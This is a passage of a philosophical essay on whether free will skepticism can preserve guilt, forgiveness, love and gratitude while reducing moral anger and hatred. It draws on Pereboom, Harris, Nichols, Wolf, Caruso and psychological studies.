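Guilt seems to presuppose that one deserves blame, so a skeptic would have to give it up, at least in its usual form. Critics worry that without guilt people would have no motive to apologize or improve. Waller replies that if he struck a friend in a fit of anger, he would be appalled at what he did and distressed that he was capable of it. He would be even more disturbed if his friend had hardly provoked him and he'd had time to think, because the blow would then reveal more about his character.

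Shaun Nichols objected that regret is too vague a notion for us to know whether it could replace guilt. Pereboom answers with a comparison by the philosopher Hilary Bok. When a relationship with someone you love collapses, you are heartbroken because you have lost something that matters to you, not because you deserve to suffer or are punishing yourself. Bok thinks that people who have done wrong suffer in a similar way when they realize that they have betrayed their own standards. This pain would give Peter a reason to apologize to Anna and take his course on anger, whether or not he thinks he deserves the pain.

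The comparison works for people who care about their standards. Belief in desert might also help someone who doesn't yet care enough about them, by making him feel that he owes something for what he did. Pereboom thinks it implausible that Bok's kind of guilt would be less effective, but he cites no study comparing the two.

Coyne's *Sam Harris* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) summarizes one of Harris's podcasts, in which he claims that giving up free will provides a basis for real forgiveness. But excusing someone is different from forgiving him. If Anna learns that Peter hit her during a seizure, she excuses him and has nothing to forgive. If determinism excused everyone in the same way, nobody would need forgiveness.

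Pereboom can avoid this result because he thinks a wrong still counts against the person who did it. Suppose a friend has wronged you several times in the same way, and you have decided to see less of him. He then apologizes and sincerely means to change. In his 2009 article, Pereboom says you can forgive him by no longer treating what he did as a reason to weaken your friendship. You can also do this if he has not apologized. The only part of forgiveness a skeptic loses is the willingness to overlook deserved punishment or blame, and Dana Nelkin argues that forgiveness does not require this.

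In his 2021 book, Pereboom describes forgiveness as renouncing the stance of protest. This fits cases where the victim is generous to someone who has not changed, but it fits less well when the wrongdoer has already changed. The victim's protest then has little left to achieve, so giving it up looks sensible rather than generous. Yet people are often most grateful for forgiveness when they have already changed and know they had no right to it.

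### Whether believers hate less

People who believe that hatred and resentment are never warranted may go on feeling them. Pereboom writes that accepting hard incompatibilism is unlikely, on its own, to solve the problem of moral anger. He adopts Nichols's distinction between "narrow-profile" reactions, which are immediate, and "wide-profile" ones, which last longer and can involve reflection. Anna will be angry as soon as Peter hits her, whatever she believes about free will. Over the following weeks she may go over what he did and think about what he deserves. Pereboom thinks a skeptic can often change this later anger, because the belief in desert helps to keep it going. Spinoza similarly hoped that people could change such emotions with practice.

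The legal scholar Barbara Fried points out in *Beyond Blame* (Boston Review, 2013) that four decades of research have traced much of our conduct to accidents of biology and circumstance. She thinks this research did not make people less eager to blame. This is only weak evidence against Harris, because most people who read about such research do not conclude that nobody is responsible. The experiments on punishment are no more decisive, since reading an attack on free will had little reliable effect.

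Research on mental disorder provides better evidence about how causal explanations affect people's attitudes. Campaigners had hoped that the public would treat people with conditions such as schizophrenia better if it knew that the conditions had biological causes. *The "side effects" of medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) combined 28 experiments on the effects of biological and genetic explanations.

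| Attitude towards people with a disorder | Effect of the explanation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Blaming them for it | −0.32 |
| Seeing them as dangerous | +0.20 |
| Doubting that they will recover | +0.26 |
| Wanting to keep away from them | No clear effect |

The explanations reduced blame, as Harris would expect, but they did not make participants more willing to have people with mental disorders as neighbors or colleagues. They also seemed to make these people look more dangerous, though publication bias may account for that result. Loughman and Haslam (2018), in *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*, reviewed 26 studies of explanations that refer specifically to the brain. In the experiments, these explanations did not reduce blame, and they made participants see people with disorders as more dangerous, expect less recovery and want more distance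 from them.

These effects are small, and the participants were mostly judging people who had done nothing wrong. A biological explanation of schizophrenia also sets one group apart from everyone else, while a free will skeptic thinks the same kind of causes explain everyone's behavior, including her own. This belief might make her feel closer to a criminal, as Harris hopes. But the research shows that people can blame someone less without feeling any warmer towards him.

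### Whether less anger would be better

Nichols argued in 2007 that we should keep moral anger because it does a great deal of good. His main evidence came from economic experiments by Ernst Fehr and his colleagues. In a typical game, four strangers each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common fund. Each unit they put in becomes 1.6 units, split equally among the four, so a player gets back only 0.4 of each unit she contributes. She earns the most by giving nothing, but the group earns the most if everyone gives everything.

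By the tenth round, players who could not punish one another were contributing less than 20 percent of what they had. From the eleventh round, they could pay to punish one another, and contributions immediately rose above 60 percent and reached 90 percent within a few more rounds. In another experiment, a player could give up one unit to take three away from someone else. These players knew they would never meet again, so they had nothing to gain by punishing, but many still paid to punish those who had contributed less than average. About half of the people who were only watching a game also paid to punish players who did not cooperate. Fehr and his colleague Simon Gächter concluded that anger was the motive.

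Pereboom accepts that fear of angry people can make others cooperate, but says Nichols leaves out the harm that anger does. In the games, for example, a player who gives up one unit to take three away from another destroys four units in total. Each extra unit contributed gains the group only 0.6, so the group breaks even only if the punishment leads to almost seven extra units of contributions. Outside the laboratory, Pereboom adds, angry people rarely punish in the right amount, and the people they punish become angry in turn.

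The penalties in these games were also fines, which Pereboom allows on the grounds that they do good. A computer that automatically fined selfish players might keep contributions just as high without anyone getting angry. Anger is more useful where no authority can impose fines, because someone must then be willing to punish others at a loss to themselves.

Nichols doubts that sadness could replace anger, because sad people tend to withdraw. Babies who become sad when they can't get what they want tend to give up, while angry babies keep trying. Pereboom answers that adults can combine sadness with resolve, as people do when they rebuild a town after a hurricane. Nichols thinks resolve is too weak for most people, and points out that many teenagers have sex although they believe they may go to hell for it. Pereboom replies that this example counts against punishment too, because the teenagers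 are ignoring the worst punishment anyone could imagine.

Pereboom cites less punitive prisons in Finland and the Netherlands as evidence that gentler methods work. He also cites modern animal trainers, who have largely replaced punishment with rewards because punished animals become fearful, aggressive or apathetic. The trainers are a doubtful model for Anna, because they control the animals' food and surroundings and she has no such power over Peter. Angry people are often the weaker party, and anger may give them the courage to resist. Pereboom would have them rely on protest or the measured aggressive stance, though he admits that oppressors such as slave owners used violence to prevent even this.

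Hieronymi also suggests that if anger does harm because people respond to it badly, perhaps they should learn to be less defensive when someone is angry with them.

Nichols could be right that we need anger, and Harris could still be right that we would be better off without hatred. The players in Fehr's games had no reason to stay angry with someone who began to contribute, but a person who hates a whole class of people does not stop hating them when they behave well. People who believe in free will can agree with Harris about this, since Jozef Nabel's 60 years of regret did him no good, whatever had caused the murderer to act as he did.

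## Whether love and gratitude survive

People who would gladly give up hatred may not want to lose love too. If nobody is the true source of his cruelty, the same is true of his kindness, and Spinoza concluded that belief in necessity weakens love as well as hatred. Harris disagrees. He claims that disbelief in free will removes the grounds for hatred but not for love, which we can call the asymmetry claim.

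### Babies, puppies and bears

Harris argues in *Life Without Free Will*, a 2012 essay on his website, that we can hate someone only if we see him as the ultimate author of his thoughts and actions and believe that he could and should have behaved differently. He thinks love requires only that we care about someone and enjoy her company. We want her to be happy, and happiness matters whether or not anyone has free will.

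Miessler (2015), in *The Difference Between Love and Hate in a World Without Free Will*, credits the distinction between love and hate to Harris's debates and adds examples. We love puppies, babies and senile relatives although we know they are not responsible for how they are. But if a bear injured a friend in the woods, most of us would feel fear or repulsion rather than hatred.

In his 2021 post on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne agrees with Harris that giving up free will rids us of hatred. He accepts the same about arrogance but does not mention love. The point about arrogance suggests a problem for the asymmetry claim. If I should not take credit for my generosity because I did not make myself generous, I should not give other people credit for theirs. That seems to threaten gratitude, and perhaps the kind of love that includes admiration.

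Miessler's examples also compare feelings of different kinds. Loving a baby does not involve thinking the baby deserves anything, while hating an attacker often involves thinking he deserves to suffer. The table sorts some warm and hostile feelings by whether they usually involve a belief that someone deserves something.

| | Usually without a belief in desert | Usually with a belief in desert |
|---|---|---|
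| Warm | Love for a baby | Gratitude for a sacrifice |
| Hostile | Fear of a bear | Resentment of a betrayal |

Free will skepticism does not threaten love for a baby or fear of a bear, but it seems to threaten both gratitude and resentment. Harris therefore needs to show that love between adults can survive skepticism as love for a baby does, and that hatred, unlike fear of a bear, cannot. Racial hatred counts against his claim about hatred, because it does not require believing that its victims could have been different.

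### What adults love each other for

Examples about babies and puppies would not have persuaded P. F. Strawson, because he counted the love two adults feel for each other among the reactive attitudes.

Pereboom answers by looking at why adults love each other. A woman may love her husband for his looks, his manner or his intelligence, or because he reminds her of someone she was fond of as a child. He deserves no credit for any of these. She may love him mainly for his kindness, but Pereboom thinks kindness is lovable whether or not it merits praise. In his view, loving someone is most fundamentally wishing them well, taking on many of their aims as your own and wanting to be with them, and you can do all this without believing that anyone has free will.

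This is convincing about love, but someone could equally say that cruelty is hateful whether or not it merits blame. A better reason for treating the two emotions differently is that people who hate someone often want him to suffer, and they need a justification for acting on that wish. They usually find it in the belief that he deserves to suffer. People who love someone want her to be well, and they don't first have to show that she deserves it. If nobody deserves anything, people lose their usual justification for acting on hatred, but they don't need that justification to love.

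That point supports a weaker claim than Harris's, because it concerns how we may treat people, not whether our feelings rest on a false belief. It also has exceptions. A manager who gives his lazy son a job that a stranger would do better is acting out of love, but he still owes the stranger a justification.

### Wolf's cold world

In *The Importance of Free Will* (1981), Susan Wolf imagined people who always took the objective attitude toward one another. They would feel no admiration or gratitude. They could still find one another amusing or useful, and might enjoy somebody's presence as they would a favorite song. Wolf thought such a world would be so lonely and cold that almost anyone would shudder at it.

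According to Coren (2019), in *Freedom, Gratitude, and Resentment*, the medieval philosopher Peter John Olivi similarly held that our attitudes toward one another would be senseless without a firm belief in free will, and that these attitudes make it obvious that we have free will. Olivi might be right that the attitudes depend on the belief, but that would not make the belief true, just as a child's letters to Santa Claus make sense only if she believes in him but are no evidence that he exists.

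Pereboom agrees with P. F. Strawson that a permanently objective attitude would seriously damage relationships, but denies that skeptics have to adopt it. They give up only the attitudes that presuppose basic desert, and he thinks the remaining attitudes, together with some substitutes, are enough for good relationships. Hard incompatibilism gives no one a reason to manage people or keep them at a distance, though someone who already tends to do so may continue after reading Pereboom.

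Tamler Sommers replies to Wolf differently in *The Objective Attitude* (2007). He accepts the objective attitude but denies that it is cold. He argues that we can see people as natural things without forgetting that they are conscious and can feel joy and suffering. A woman who regards her sister as the product of genes and upbringing can still laugh at her jokes, worry when she is ill and miss her when she is away. Sommers also thinks that our commitment to the attitudes that presuppose responsibility could fade gradually, often without our noticing, so we would not need constant effort to suppress them.

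Wolf's comparison with a song supports Sommers's view more than her own. A friend can care about us, which a song can't do, and much of the value of friendship lies in that care. Skeptics can accept that a friend's affection is real while holding that she did not control its causes. If Wolf's objective attitude means ignoring what other people feel toward us, the world she describes would be cold, but skepticism doesn't require us to ignore those feelings.

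In *Reactive Attitudes and Personal Relationships* (2016), Per-Erik Milam responds to critics who had argued that people without reactive attitudes could not take what others do personally, and that valuable relationships require them to. Milam denies both claims and thinks the critics underestimate other moral emotions. Suppose Anna learns that a close friend has been mocking her to their colleagues. Even if she does not resent the mockery, she can take it personally. She can be hurt and disappointed that *her* friend mocked *her*, and she would not feel the same if strangers had mocked someone else.

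### Promises, consent and paternalism

Relationships depend on more than emotions. In *Hard Incompatibilism and the Participant Attitude* (2019), Justin Coates argues that hard incompatibilists cannot explain how a promise creates an obligation, why consent matters, or what is wrong with interfering in someone's life for her own good. If he is right, skeptics would have to change their relationships radically even if they could keep love.

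Such an argument might use an example modeled on Pereboom's four cases. Suppose neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum promise to give them his house. The promise does not seem to bind him. If the button is not relevantly different from the ordinary causes of a promise, then no promise binds anyone. One could make the same argument about a patient whom the neuroscientists cause to consent to an operation.

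A skeptic can answer that consent has little to do with desert. A patient consents if she understands the operation and agrees to it without force or deception. Doctors need her agreement because it is her body and she will live with the result. This does not imply that she would deserve to suffer if she chose badly. John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism partly because an adult usually knows her own feelings and circumstances better than anyone else, and that is true whether or not she has free will.

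The answer works for ordinary cases of consent and paternalism, but it commits the skeptic to saying that the button invalidates an agreement while ordinary causes do not. Promises are harder for Pereboom, because he may have to give up moral obligation if determinism is true. He could say that breaking a promise is bad because people rely on promises. This covers most promises, but not one a woman makes to her dying father when nobody else is listening.

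### Freely given love

Some people think that love is worth more when it is freely given. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God explains that he left people free to disobey him because love they could not withhold would have proved nothing and given him no pleasure. Robert Kane, the libertarian who wrote about self-forming actions, makes a similar claim about love between people. Pereboom reports that Kane accepts that parents often love their children without willing to, but thinks we also want a kind of love whose "ultimate source" lies in the other person's will, and that such love would mean less to us if we thought instinct or circumstances had determined it.

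Pereboom asks when, if ever, the will helps to produce love. A couple may decide to save a failing relationship, two students who have to share a room may decide to get along, and a woman in an arranged marriage may decide to do whatever she can to love her husband. Her husband may be very glad that she made this decision. Pereboom does not see what the husband would gain if she had also made it freely, in the sense that would make her deserve praise. Most of us would also prefer that the people who love us had not needed to decide to love us.

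Søren Kierkegaard suggested that a good marriage involves a commitment that husband and wife continually renew. Pereboom agrees that such a marriage might be highly desirable. But he thinks the repeated decisions could have all their value if they expressed what each spouse deeply cares about, whatever caused them to care.

Van Inwagen's replays suggest that Pereboom is right. Suppose a wife is torn about whether to leave her husband, and she stays. If God replayed that evening a thousand times, she would stay in 503 of the replays and leave in 497, with the same feelings beforehand. Her husband would hardly feel more loved on learning this than if she had stayed in all thousand. Kane could answer that her decision need not be torn to be free, as long as she formed her character through earlier torn decisions. But then her husband would have to care whether some choice she made at nineteen,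 before they met, was undetermined, and few husbands care about that.

People care whether someone stays with them out of affection or for the money. These are different causes of the same behavior, and the difference would matter just as much in a deterministic world.

### Love potions and implanted kindness

Some ways of causing love spoil it. Pereboom imagines that Ann manipulates your brain so that you cannot see the flaws in her character, and slips a love potion into your morning coffee. He agrees that this would be objectionable. In a second version, you have a habit of falling for people who harm you, partly because you overlook qualities such as kindness. Ann's drug removes this habit, so you appreciate her good qualities and cannot help loving her. Pereboom thinks this is much less troubling, although Ann has determined you to love her in both versions. He concludes that causing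 someone's love is objectionable only when it is done in certain ways.

Many readers will still dislike that Ann drugged you in secret in the second version, but that is a complaint about her behavior and need not count against your love. If you had taken the same drug on a doctor's advice and then met Ann, your love for her would seem as good as anyone's.

Bohner (2023), in *Responsibility Scepticism and the Reactive Attitudes*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Calgary, uses manipulation against the optimistic skeptics, whose case depends on the claim that determined actions are relevantly similar to manipulated ones. Bohner describes cases of invasive manipulation that involve a radical reversal of roles, and argues that the manipulation makes both love and forgiveness unfitting. If determined actions are relevantly similar, determinism should make them unfitting too. The skeptic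 can avoid this conclusion by saying that manipulation differs from ordinary causes, but compatibilists already argue this.

Reversing Mele's story about Sally and Chuck shows the difficulty. Suppose the psychologists give Sally's values to Chuck, who enjoys killing. He wakes up gentle and sincerely remorseful, and he begs his victims' families to forgive him. Some of them may still feel that forgiving him would be a mistake, because he did not arrive at his remorse himself, and that it would be odd to love him for kindness that the psychologists gave him overnight.

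Pereboom can reply that his four cases concern only basic desert. He holds that no difference between the button and ordinary causes affects whether Plum deserves blame, but those differences could still affect something else. Suppose one student believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia because she read it in an atlas, and another because a hypnotist told him to believe it. According to a skeptic, neither deserves credit in the basic sense, but only her belief came from a reliable source. Love can differ in a similar way. Ann's potion would have made you love her even if she had been cruel, whereas ordinary love usually responds, at least roughly, to what the other person is like.

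Compatibilists will point out that they say much the same about blame, that a cause matters if it bypasses a person's judgment. Pereboom therefore has to explain why the kind of cause matters for love but not for desert. He can say that to deserve to suffer for what she did, a person would need control over where her motives came from, whereas to love someone well she needs only to see him fairly clearly and care about him. Compatibilists will reject the requirement for desert, but the two requirements are consistent.

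Bohner also argues that the attitudes we need for relationships all require people to own their actions, and that the skeptical view seems to threaten this ownership. Whether it does depends on what ownership involves. If people own the actions that express who they are, skeptics can accept ownership, but then Chuck owns his new kindness too. If people must also have grown into their characters over time and helped to shape them, most people still own their actions, but Chuck does not own his kindness. Determinism does not prevent anyone from growing into a character. Skepticism would threaten ownership only if ownership required people to be the ultimate source of what they are, and it is hard to see why their friends should demand that.

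Our doubts about Chuck may not last, either. If he were still gentle after twenty years, few of his new friends would think their affection misplaced. We also accept some causes of love that bypass judgment. Hormones probably help mothers love their newborns, and we still consider that love real.

### The parts of gratitude

Gratitude is harder to defend than love because it usually includes the thought that someone deserves credit. Suppose that after Peter hits Anna, her neighbor Ruth lets her sleep in the spare room for a month. Pereboom distinguishes several things Anna may feel or believe.

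| Part of Anna's gratitude | Can a skeptic keep it? |
|---|---|
| She is thankful to Ruth | Yes, since we can be thankful to a small child for a kindness without holding the child morally responsible |
| She feels joy at what Ruth did for her | Yes, and expressing it can create goodwill between them |
| She believes that Ruth deserves credit in the basic sense | No |

Ruth differs from a small child in ways that have nothing to do with basic desert. She knew that a month with a guest would be tiring and that Peter might turn up at her door, and she offered the room anyway because she cared what happened to Anna. A skeptic can recognize all of this, and so need not thank Ruth the way we often thank small children, partly to teach them to be kind, which she would find patronizing. The skeptic can also be more thankful to Ruth than to a landlord who left a flat unlocked by mistake.

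Many people also feel that they owe a benefactor something. Anna might later look after Ruth's children because she is fond of Ruth and wants to help. She could not say that Ruth had earned this help in the basic sense, but close friends do not usually keep careful track of what they have earned from each other.

Skeptics who defend gratitude in this way risk defending resentment too. If Anna's gratitude can simply respond to Ruth's good will, her resentment can simply respond to Peter's ill will, and neither depends on basic desert. If both emotions do include a belief in desert, a skeptic has to remove it from both. She can still encourage the thankfulness that remains and discourage the anger, because thankfulness tends to do good and anger often does harm, but people who believe in free will can give the same reason.

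### Whether praise needs less freedom than blame

Under Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin's theory, Ruth might deserve credit even if she could not have done otherwise. They hold that a person is responsible for an action if she has the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does wrong had this ability only if she could have acted differently. But someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is using the ability, so it does not matter whether she could also have done wrong.

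In *Freedom within Reason* (1990), Wolf imagines two women on different beaches, each of whom sees a child struggling in the water and swims out to save him. The first could have stayed on the beach, but the second understood the child's need so clearly that she could not have. Wolf sees no reason to praise the second woman less.

Ordinary judgments show a similar pattern. In 2003 the psychologists David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Peter Salovey reported that an overwhelming impulse reduced the blame people assigned for a harmful act, such as smashing a car window in uncontrollable anger, but not the praise they gave for a kind one, such as giving a homeless man a jacket out of uncontrollable sympathy.

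If determinism takes away the ability to do otherwise, Wolf and Nelkin's theory seems to allow what Harris wants, a world in which people can deserve praise but not blame. Nelkin does not draw this conclusion, because she thinks determinism is compatible with the ability that blame requires. Hard incompatibilists cannot draw it either, because Pereboom's objection to basic desert is about where actions come from, not about alternatives, and it applies equally to good actions. Suppose neuroscientists had pressed a button that made Ruth generous for one afternoon, and she offered Anna the room that afternoon. Many people would give the neuroscientists at least some of the credit. Wolf could insist that Ruth still acted for the right reasons and deserves all the credit, but a skeptic who agreed would have trouble explaining why Plum deserves no blame for acting for bad reasons.

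Skeptics have a more modest reason to treat praise leniently. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to hurt people on the grounds that they deserve it, and praising Ruth hurts nobody. But giving people credit can do harm, because someone who thinks rich people deserve their wealth may easily conclude that poor people deserve their poverty.

### Studies of gratitude and passionate love

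Psychologists have tested whether people who doubt free will feel less grateful. In *You Didn't Have to Do That* (2014), Michael MacKenzie, Kathleen Vohs and Roy Baumeister found that people who believed more strongly in free will tended to be more grateful in general. They then altered people's belief in free will in three experiments. Participants whose belief they had weakened felt less grateful for events in their past, for a favor someone did them in the laboratory and for an imagined favor.

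In the experiment with the imagined favor, participants whose belief in free will had been weakened thought that the person doing the favor had less free will, and so was less sincerely motivated. This may also explain why they felt less grateful. If so, they had misunderstood free will skepticism. A skeptic can accept that Ruth sincerely wanted to help Anna, while thinking that causes beyond Ruth's control made her want to.

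The experimental results are also uncertain, since the 2022 meta-analysis could not correct them for publication bias. The texts usually used to weaken belief in free will do so only slightly. Even if gratitude fell by just as much, an experiment would need about 190 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The correlation between belief in free will and gratitude does not depend on these texts, but it could have other causes. For example, some religions teach people both that they have free will and that they should give thanks.

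Jordane Boudesseul and colleagues found in online studies (*Free Love?*, 2016) that people who believed more strongly in free will tended to report more passionate feelings for their partners. This does not show that belief in free will strengthens love, because people who are happily in love may feel more in control of their lives and therefore agree more readily with statements about free will.

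### Caruso on love and friendship

Caruso devotes a chapter of *How to Live Well without Free Will* to love and friendship, and he claims more than that love would survive. He argues that giving up belief in free will frees us from moral anger, makes room for compassion and connection, and helps us develop virtues such as empathy, humility and loving-kindness. If so, friends and couples should get along better once they stop believing that anyone deserves blame.

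Research on marriage gives him some support. In *Attributions in Marriage* (1990), Frank Fincham and Thomas Bradbury reviewed studies of how spouses explain each other's behavior. Unhappy spouses tended to attribute a partner's bad behavior to lasting faults and selfish motives, and to blame the partner for it, while happy spouses were more likely to make allowances. If a husband forgets his wife's birthday, a happy wife may think he has been overworked.

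But when a partner did something kind, happy spouses in these studies tended to attribute it to his character rather than his circumstances. A skeptic can do this too, because she accepts that actions express what people are like. She cannot, however, consistently treat his kindness as truly his and his forgetfulness as merely something that happened to him. The research therefore supports being generous to the people we love more than it supports applying one theory to everything they do.

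Compassion and loving-kindness also differ from friendship because a person can feel them for everyone, including strangers and people she would avoid. Harris thinks compassion for a serial killer could be rational, but he does not suggest befriending the killer. Someone who wants to be loved usually wants to be loved as a particular person, for what he is like. If his wife felt only the compassion she has for all beings shaped by conditions beyond their control, he would not have the love he wants. Besides the virtues he lists, Caruso needs something like Pereboom's account of what adults love each other for.

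In endorsements printed in Caruso's book, Sapolsky praises it as optimistic and even inspiring, and John Lemos, who has defended Kane's libertarianism, recommends it to anyone who thinks we are better off believing in free will. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so they are weak evidence of how well the argument will withstand criticism.

Carroll's view is more useful because he believes in free will and had already debated it with Caruso. Introducing their conversation in September 2026, he said that they disagree about what to call certain things but are "really not that far apart" on the substance. He also thought it was very clear that Caruso rejects free will because of the consequences of talking as if people had it, especially the idea that they might deserve punishment. That is part of Caruso's motivation, but Caruso also argues from luck and manipulation, and those arguments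 would be just as strong if belief in free will did no harm.

Carroll is probably right that they disagree little about friendship. Both think people make choices, and both could thank Ruth for choosing to help Anna. They would disagree about her only if Carroll thinks she deserves credit in the basic sense, which a compatibilist does not have to think.
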